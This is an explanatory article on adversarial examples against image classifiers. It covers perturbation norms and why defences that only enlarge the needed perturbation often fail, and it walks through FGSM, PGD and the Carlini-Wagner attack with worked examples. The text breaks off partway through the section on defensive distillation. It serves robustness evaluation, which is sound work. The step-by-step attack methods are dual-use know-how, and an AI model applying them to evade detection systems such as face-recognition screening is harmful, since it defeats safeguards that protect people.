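# Why gradient-based attacks defeat defences that aim only to enlarge the adversarial perturbation

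## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is the size an attacker needs measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model, computed to make the model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can replace a correct label with a wrong one. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name. In one demonstration, they altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled every one an ostrich. Across 64 examples, the alteration averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

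Researchers have since proposed many defences, and some are considered successful if the attacker needs a larger change than before. Although "larger" is easy to define, the smallest change that works is hard to find, and much of the trouble with these defences comes from that difficulty.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, uses this format. The other two test sets common in this field are MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

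For each class the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "cat". The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship.

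Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, guided by the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The same calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker uses this second gradient to change the image so that the loss increases, while keeping the weights fixed.

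### Size, and the smallest size that works

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm, the rule for turning 3,072 small changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 is the number of changed pixels. Repainting three pixels of a photograph gives a size of 3, however different the new colours are.
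- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). Turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives a size of 1, and so does changing a hundred such pixels by 0.1 each.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 of its 255 steps gives a size of 8/255, or about 0.031.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an evaluation allows the attacker to make. A common budget is 0.031 in the L∞ norm, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used for most of the defences they examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A budget means little unless its norm is also stated. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behaved differently under L0 and L∞ attacks, and concluded that measuring robustness in L∞ alone may not be enough.

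With a norm fixed, the minimum perturbation of an input x is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ

where x + δ must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Another name for d(x) is the input's margin, since it is the distance from x to the nearest point where the model errs. If the model already gets x wrong, d(x) is zero.

This definition fits an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, so the smallest change that works is at least as large. Athalye and Wagner's group used targeted attacks on ImageNet because it has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only change the label from "German shepherd" to "Doberman". Resistance to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show than resistance to targeted ones.

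Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluating defences against white-box attackers, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. Robustness to every white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

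### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input value, and picks one of two classes by the score's sign. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and a score of 0.6, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by ε and raises each value that has a negative weight by ε. Every one of these changes takes 0.01ε off the score. Together they take off 3,072 × 0.01 × ε = 30.72ε, so the score reaches zero at

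ε = 0.6 / 30.72 ≈ 0.0195

or about 5/255 per pixel value. Any further step, however small, changes the label. No smaller L∞ perturbation can do it, because changes of at most ε per value cannot move the score by more than 30.72ε. (The example ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and have no room to move.)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formulas. The L∞ minimum is the absolute score divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 minimum divides the absolute score by ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w, and is the distance from a point to a plane. Here ‖w‖₂ is 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554, so the L2 minimum is about 1.08. Because all the weights have the same magnitude, both formulas lead to the same altered picture. The same perturbation has a size of 0.0195 in L∞ and 1.08 in L2, so sizes measured in different norms are not comparable.

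A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 can turn a single value from black to white, which moves the score by 0.01. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same length can move the score by 0.55. The direction of each change matters just as much. If the attacker raised or lowered each value by 0.0195 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.011, which is 1/55 of the shift the attacker needs.

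Szegedy and colleagues had seen this gap between random and computed changes in real networks. On MNIST, perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that, in general, with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs. The paper tests this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. That would be a large change to a photograph, but MNIST digits stay readable because they are almost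 pure black and white. On ImageNet, where images have far more inputs, Carlini and Wagner could make a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

If the weights shrink in proportion as inputs are added, mn stays constant and the attacker gains nothing. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the attacker's advantage depends on whether the score is small compared with the norm of w, as it usually is when w and the input vector are high-dimensional and point in random directions.

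Researchers dispute how far linearity explains the vulnerability of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and Carlini and Wagner accepted the idea in 2016. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing how a network's output bends along a straight line away from an image. It found substantial non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more in the attack direction than in random ones. This counts heavily against linearity as the full explanation. But the gradient still gives a useful direction for each pixel at the current point, and iterative attacks recompute it after every small step.

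### Two ways to score a defence

One could score a model by averaging the minimum perturbation size d(x) over all test images, with a larger average meaning a better defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide each perturbation's length by the length of the image. Some researchers prefer the median, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

The alternative is to fix a budget ε and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to that size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust accuracy at fixed L∞ and L2 budgets.

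The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose that model A has a minimum perturbation of 0.035 on every image, while model B has 0.01 on half of them and 0.09 on the rest. Model B has the higher average, 0.05 against 0.035, but at a budget of 0.031 model A has 100% robust accuracy and model B only 50%. An attacker who is free to choose the images will target model B's weak half, which can't be identified from the average.

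Testing at a single budget also leaves out information. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at several L∞ budgets. Two of the models below were trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) at a fixed budget. The third was trained with the paper's own method, which adjusts the budget for each image.

| Model | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
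|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Trained at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Budget adjusted per image | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

The three models are about a point apart at 8/255 but differ clearly at every other size. Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 individual training images, this time in L2. Fixed-budget training left 37.8% of them with margins below 0.05, while pushing some others beyond the training budget of 2.5. With the adjusted budget, 20.4% had margins below 0.05.

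Plotting robust accuracy against every budget shows both kinds of information. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by the area under this curve. If the curve comes from true minimum perturbations, the area equals their average size, with a size of zero for images the model already misclassifies.

### What an attack can and cannot establish

All of this requires knowing d(x), which the formula gives for a linear model. For a deep network of ordinary size, computing d(x) exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run an attack and record the size of the perturbation it finds.

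If an attack finds a misclassified image at a distance of 0.02 from the original, then d(x) is at most 0.02, and a better attack may lower this upper bound. If the attack instead searches within 0.03 as thoroughly as its method allows and finds no misclassified image, the failure gives no bound on d(x), because the true minimum might lie beyond 0.03 or the attack might have searched in the wrong direction.

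Security needs a lower bound on d(x), a guarantee that it exceeds ε whatever method the attacker uses. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that none can work. Only a proof, called a certificate, can show this. Carlini and colleagues note in their guide to evaluation that even a certificate covers only the inputs someone has checked, not new ones.

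On very small networks, the upper bounds can be fairly tight. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from adversarial examples found by a strong iterative attack and used a verification program to close in on the true minimum distance. The program repeatedly checked whether any adversarial example existed within a given distance, halving the interval of uncertainty each time. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units. In the 38 of 90 L∞ cases where the program finished, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum. The attack was off by about 12% on average, though in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. The verification problem is NP-complete, and the other 52 cases ran out of time even on a network this small.

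A weak attack can greatly overestimate the perturbation needed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet with their own iterative method and with a one-step method. The average relative perturbation was 0.0019 with the iterative method and 0.047 with the one-step method, about 25 times as large on the same network. Part of that gap arose because they ran the one-step method with a single step size, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images. The measurement also depends on the software used. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and none found the smallest known perturbation every time. One attack scored 91% of the best achievable result in its original code and about 26% in another library, largely because of a different default setting.

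Robust accuracy has the same problem. Every image on which the attack fails counts in the model's favour, even if a stronger attack would succeed, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet classifier kept 48.4% accuracy at 4/255 under 100 steps of a standard iterative attack. On the same 1,000 images, it kept 42.4% under AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that RobustBench uses. The gap was larger in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), where a new attack cut one MNIST model's robust accuracy by more than 22 percentage points.

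A defence can therefore improve its score without changing d(x), by making the attack less successful. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) reports results where it is hard to tell whether this happened. Adversarial training often greatly increased the average perturbation that an attack needed, but the average lower bound that the researchers could prove almost never improved and often got worse. The margins may have grown while the proof technique was too weak to detect it, or the attack may have become worse at finding small perturbations that still existed. The attack's upper bounds alone were not enough to determine which.

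## Why would a defender try to make the perturbation larger or more visible?

A defence that really enlarged the minimum perturbation, d(x), would be useful. If d(x) grows for every image, then at any budget ε an attacker can fool the model on fewer images than before, or at worst on the same ones. This holds for every attack method, including those not yet invented.

A larger change may also be harder for the attacker to make. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) give the example of spam. A spammer can alter a few features of an email, but altering many is hard, because the email still has to deliver its advertisement. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise most defences against small perturbations, but they accept that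 a malware detector that makes mistakes can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for a malware author to change.

Anyone who can edit an image file can change all of its pixels about as easily as one, so the case for forcing a larger perturbation in images rests mainly on the chance that somebody will notice it. Papernot and colleagues assume that an attacker has to keep the total change small to escape detection, especially by people, and remark that making adversarial examples with large perturbations would be trivial. They also regard inputs very far from the training data as irrelevant to security, since a person could easily spot them. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) similarly write in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* that several defences of the time force the attacker to make larger changes, which leave visible artifacts.

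Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, apply the argument to systems in which a human operator works alongside the model. An operator who can see the perturbation knows why the model failed and can therefore recover from the mistake. If the perturbation is invisible, the error has no apparent cause. Even Gilmer's group grants that subtlety helps an attacker, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it.

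### Four premises

The case rests on four premises:

1. The measured increase is real. The smallest perturbation that works has grown, and not just the smallest one that a particular attack finds.
2. Hiding the model withholds what the attacker needs. Without the weights, an outsider cannot find the small perturbations that a white-box attacker would find.
3. A larger change looks larger to people.
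4. A change that people can see stops the attack.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold, but not every defence needs all four. If the minimum perturbation has grown, it has grown for every attacker, so the defender doesn't need to hide the model. Secrecy matters when small perturbations still exist and the defender hopes outsiders won't find them. A defender who relies on each change being a disadvantage to the attacker, as with spam, doesn't need anyone to notice the changes.

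Whether a measured increase is real depends on the attack used to measure it. Papernot's group proposed defensive distillation, which seemed to enlarge the perturbation until Carlini and Wagner slightly modified the attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016).

How much it helps to keep a model secret depends on what else the attacker can get. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers by what they know. The strongest has both the network and its training data, followed by one with the architecture and weights, one with similar training data but no knowledge of the network, and one who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The weakest has a collection of past inputs and outputs and cannot choose new ones. Hiding the model leaves an attacker with less knowledge, but that does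 not help much if one of the weaker attackers can train a surrogate model, compute perturbations on it and use them against the hidden one. Papernot and colleagues accept in their distillation paper that skilled attackers can do this, so they assume an attacker with access to the model.

The size of a perturbation is also an uncertain guide to how visible it is. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. They also show pictures at the same L2 distance from an original that look very different from one another. Researchers often choose ε on the assumption that nobody can see a change of that size, but Ding and colleagues cite studies in which common values of ε allowed visible changes.

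There is some evidence that larger perturbations are easier to see. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, each in five versions. One version was untouched, and the others were adversarial examples with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to decide whether someone had perturbed each picture. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but identified most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

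The conditions made the changes fairly easy to notice, though. The participants had seen examples of perturbed photographs beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw several versions of the same bird. An operator at work would usually see only one version and have no particular reason to be suspicious. Gilmer's group notes more generally that whether people notice a change depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look for it.

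A visible change stops an attack only if somebody is watching and can step in. Suppose a face-recognition camera screens an entrance for banned visitors. A banned visitor needs a disguise that passes for an ordinary face only if there are also guards at the entrance. Otherwise, any disguise that fools the camera will do, however odd it looks. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, who discuss this case, could not find a convincing example of a real product or service where the attacker's change had to be impossible to notice.

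### A threshold from handwritten digits

A defender who relies on visibility needs to know how large a change must be before people notice it. The *Limitations* paper supplied a number that later work adopted. Its attack picks a few pixels of an MNIST digit and turns them fully white. Successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, or about 4%.

To find out how people see such images, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. One group of 74 people judged unaltered digits, recognising 97.4% as digits and classifying 95.3% correctly. Another 184 people judged 1,707 samples with varying numbers of changed pixels. When no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, they recognised about 95% of the samples as digits and classified 90% correctly.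 Above that level, correct classification fell to 71%.

When Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, they stopped the attack once it had changed more than 112 features, or 14.29% of a 784-pixel image, because they reasoned that people or an anomaly detector would detect anything larger. An attack that needed to change 113 features therefore counted as a failure and improved the defence's score. They applied the same limit to the CIFAR-10 photographs, where 112 features are less than 4% of an image's 3,072 values. Carlini and Wagner kept the limit when they attacked distilled networks, and described it as "the threshold determined to be detectable".

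Nobody asked the participants whether a digit looked altered. A person can notice white specks on a 7 and still read it as a 7. The fall from 90% to 71% shows where the changes begin to make digits unreadable, but people probably notice the changes well before that point. If so, 112 pixels is too high a limit on how many pixels an attacker can change without being noticed.

The perturbation budget is better suited to keeping the attacker from changing what the image shows. If the attacker has turned a 3 into an 8, a model that classifies it as an 8 is correct. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends that researchers choose a budget small enough to keep the true class the same, and adds that the exercise should not be mainly about human perception.

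The study is an even weaker guide to photographs. A stray white pixel stands out against the plain black background of an MNIST digit, but a photograph may have enough texture to hide it. The number of changed pixels is also a poor measure of visibility when each one changes only slightly. An L∞ attack at 1/255 can alter every pixel in a photograph, yet the people who looked at the bird photographs nearly always missed perturbations of that size. The size of each pixel's change mattered for the digits too. Papernot and colleagues varied it in a further experiment, and when it was at most 0.7 of the full range, people classified the altered digits about as well as the originals.

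### How defences pursue the goal

Ding and colleagues observe that many defences are related to enlarging the margin, although their designers do not often say so. These defences differ in which part of the system they change.

Some defenders smooth the model so that a small change to the input has little effect on the output. Defensive distillation tries to do this by training a second network on a first network's output probabilities. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.

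A stricter approach is to limit the model's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast its output can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the standard definition. A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

A perturbation of size 0.1 can then move the output by at most 0.1 × L. In a model with two classes and a single score F(x), the label changes only when the score crosses zero, so no perturbation smaller than |F(x)| / L can change the label.

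For a linear classifier, the smallest valid L in the L2 norm is ‖w‖₂, so the guaranteed distance equals the minimum perturbation. For a deep network, the guaranteed distance is usually shorter than the minimum perturbation. With more than two classes, the gap between the two highest scores replaces |F(x)|, and the L2 formula divides by a further √2. The defender therefore wants a small L and a large gap. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also calls this gap a margin, although it is a difference between scores, not a distance between images.

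The usual way to control L is to build the network from layers with known constants. Multiplying those constants gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. Brau and colleagues note that the same calculation on an ordinary trained network typically gives a very large L, which makes the guaranteed distance too small to be useful.

Margin maximisation aims to increase the distance to the decision boundary directly. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes methods that add a term to the training loss to push the boundary away from each training image until the distance reaches a chosen minimum. Adversarial training also aims to increase this distance, but less directly.

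Preprocessing defences clean the input before the model classifies it. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that an adversarial perturbation leaves an image slightly different from a natural one, so denoising may be able to remove it. The attacker then needs a change that survives the cleaning. Such input transformations and randomized smoothing are still in use, but *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) names adversarial training and its variants as the most common defences.

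The remaining approach concerns what a successful perturbation looks like. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to people. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker would have to draw something dog-like instead of adding faint noise. Deflection, a method from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), tries to push the attacker all the way to an image that people would also call a dog.

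## How does an attacker who knows the model find a small perturbation?

A white-box attacker can use the gradient in two ways, which Cinà and colleagues call fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a budget ε and looks for the perturbation within it that raises the loss the most. In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

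### One step along the sign of the gradient

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sign is +1, −1 or 0. Gradient entries of 0.003 and 40 therefore both move their pixels by +ε. This makes sense in the L∞ norm, where changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. If the model is linear, the method finds the most damaging perturbation of size at most ε. This is the perturbation that fooled the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs earlier.

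The method is approximate for a deep network, because it assumes that the slope at the original image stays the same across the whole budget, but it often works. Goodfellow's group used it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST to make a maxout network (an early type of deep network) misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

A larger budget does not always help the attacker, though. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2/255. Accuracy stayed about the same up to 32/255 and approached zero only at 128/255, where people could not recognise the pictures either.

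### Why one step can fail

A model with just two inputs shows what goes wrong. Let a and b be the changes that the attacker makes to the two input values, and let

g = 1.2 + 0.2a − b − ab

be the lead of the correct class, meaning its logit minus the logit of the only other class. The model misclassifies the input when g is below 0. The original input is at (0, 0), where g = 1.2, and the budget allows a and b to lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

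The slope of g is 0.2 − b in the a direction and −1 − a in the b direction. At the start these are 0.2 and −1, so an attacker who wants to lower g decreases a and increases b. One full step leads to (−1, 1), where

g = 1.2 − 0.2 − 1 + 1 = 1.0

and the attack fails. The cause is the term −ab. Once b is above 0.2, the slope in the a direction changes sign, and the attacker should be increasing a.

Changing the step size ε does not help. A single sign step leads to (−ε, ε), where g = 1.2 − 1.2ε + ε², which is never below 0.84. Anyone who tested the model with only this method would conclude that no perturbation of any size works.

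Now suppose that the attacker takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slopes before each one.

| Step | Slope in a | Slope in b | New position (a, b) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.9625 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.75 | (0, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.3125 |
| 4 | −0.55 | −1.25 | (0.5, 1) | −0.2 |

The first step moves a in the wrong direction, as the full step did, but the second step corrects it, and the fourth changes the label. Most of the benefit comes from recomputing the slopes. Even an attacker who kept taking full steps from (−1, 1) would reach (0, 1), where g = 0.2, and then (1, 1), where g = −0.6.

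### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin's group applied the same idea to images and called it the basic iterative method. Each step changes every pixel value by 1/255, and the attacker then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. On ImageNet, this method beat the one-step method for every ε below 48/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard attack. The name comes from the fact that raising the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss. The attack works as follows:

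1. Random start: pick a random point x⁰ within ε of the original image x.
2. Gradient: compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
3. Step: move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Projection: move the result back to the nearest point within the budget. In the L∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Values also have to stay between 0 and 1.
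5. Repeat: go back to the gradient computation, for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart: run the whole procedure again from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

The gradient, step and projection together make one formula, where Π stands for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The two-input model also shows why restarts are useful. Suppose a run with steps of 0.25 starts at (−0.9, −0.9). The slopes there are 1.1 and −0.1, so the step leads to (−1.15, −0.65), and the projection moves this back to (−1, −0.65). At that point the slope in b is zero, so b stops changing. Each further step decreases a, and the projection undoes the decrease. The run therefore stays there, with g = 1.0. A run that starts with b above 0.2 moves a in the right direction from the beginning and succeeds.

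To test how much the starting point matters in real networks, Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The group therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They accepted that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

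Extra steps and restarts still made the attack stronger. The group trained an MNIST network to resist PGD and tested it at ε = 0.3. It kept 95.6% accuracy under the one-step method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. A similar CIFAR-10 network, tested at 8/255, kept 56.1% under the one-step method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The one-step method was even more misleading for networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget, because these networks learned to resist such examples but had no robustness to PGD.

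Attacks have improved since 2017, and the conjecture now looks too strong for PGD in its original form. In the comparison by Cinà's group, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. But nearly all of them rescaled the gradient, as the sign step does, so that its magnitude did not determine how far the attack moved.

### Turning PGD into a search for the minimum

Running PGD at a fixed budget ε only shows whether the attack succeeds within that budget. To estimate the minimum perturbation, the attacker can use bisection, starting with one budget at which PGD fails and one at which it succeeds. The attacker then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval where the outcome changes. Ten tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold.

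In the two-input model, PGD from (0, 0) with steps of 0.25 succeeds at ε = 1 and fails at 0.5. The next budgets give:

- 0.75: failure
- 0.875: success
- 0.8125: success
- 0.78125: success
- 0.765625: failure

The estimate is now between 0.766 and 0.781. This model is simple enough that we can check the answer. The most damaging point within a budget ε is (ε, ε), where g = 1.2 − 0.8ε − ε², and this reaches zero when ε is about 0.766.

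With a deep network, PGD may miss an adversarial example at some budget. Bisection then moves to larger budgets and overestimates the minimum, so the result is again only an upper bound.

Cinà's group used this kind of search over ε to compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones. On CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm, the two best attacks were versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Both reached over 97% of the best achievable result, ahead of attacks designed to minimise the perturbation's size. The weakest implementation of the one-step method, with the same search over ε, reached about 63%.

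No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so evaluators now often combine several. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a set of minimum-norm attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation. They also chose how much computation to give each attack, because some improve little after the first 100 or 200 passes through the model. They tested these combinations on 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the attacks. The combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the models in the L2 norm and on up to 10 in L∞.

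### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the perturbation into the quantity that the attacker minimises. Ideally, the attacker would minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the condition that the model gives x + δ a chosen wrong label t. Gradient methods cannot use this condition directly, because the label stays the same until it suddenly changes. The attack replaces it with a penalty:

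minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0 )

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, f is 2 if the target is ship and 1 if the target is dog. It falls to zero once the target's logit is at least as high as all the others. From then on only ‖δ‖² is left to reduce, so the attack shrinks the perturbation until f rises above zero again. It therefore tends to settle on the boundary between the two labels, as close to the original image as it can get. The formula contains no perturbation budget, so the attacker does not have to guess one.

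The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack stays near the original image and the label does not change. If c is too large, the first steps reduce f as quickly as possible, almost regardless of the perturbation's size, which may end up larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. On MNIST, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the size at the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

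In the two-input model, which has only one wrong class, the attacker minimises a² + b² + c · max(g, 0). At c = 1 the minimum is at (0.2, 0.6), where g = 0.52 and the label is still correct. At c = 1.25 the minimum is on the boundary, near (0.44, 0.90). Its L2 distance from the start is 0.997, the smallest of any perturbation that works. PGD with steps of 0.25 had stopped at (0.5, 1), which is 1.12 away.

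Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the worst produced perturbations about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had commonly used. Cross-entropy depends on the softmax probabilities, which barely change near an image that the model classifies confidently but change very quickly closer to the boundary. In one measurement, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

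Several details make the attack practical:

- Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The attacker writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimises w freely.
- Descent can get stuck, so the attacker may run it from several random starting points near the image.
- Image files store whole-number intensities from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, in which case the attacker adjusts single pixels until the attack works again.

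The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent on it would reduce one pixel's change while another grew past it, and then switch back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack, find the pixel that contributes least, fix it at its original value, and repeat until the L2 attack fails.

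These attacks reached a randomly chosen wrong class on every image from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The one-step method, even with a search over ε, did so on 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images. An iterative version of the sign method succeeded on 100% and 99%, so most of the improvement over one step came from iteration. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced smaller perturbations on ImageNet, with an average L∞ size of 0.006, compared with 0.01 for the iterative sign method.

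The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it needs a separate run for every value of c. Cinà's group allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model, far fewer than Carlini-Wagner uses by default. With that limit, the weakest implementation of the attack's L∞ version did no better than the one-step method.

### Defensive distillation

The defensive distillation of Papernot and colleagues shows what can happen when researchers measure a defence with one attack. It uses a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

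softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, where the ordinary softmax gave 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defender then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network in the usual way, but with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities for each one. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
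3. Train a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot's group expected the softer labels to keep the second network from fitting the training images too closely, so that its output would vary more smoothly around each image. They also showed that, for given logits, raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They thought this lower sensitivity would remain when T was set back to 1, because the weights stay the same, but they acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

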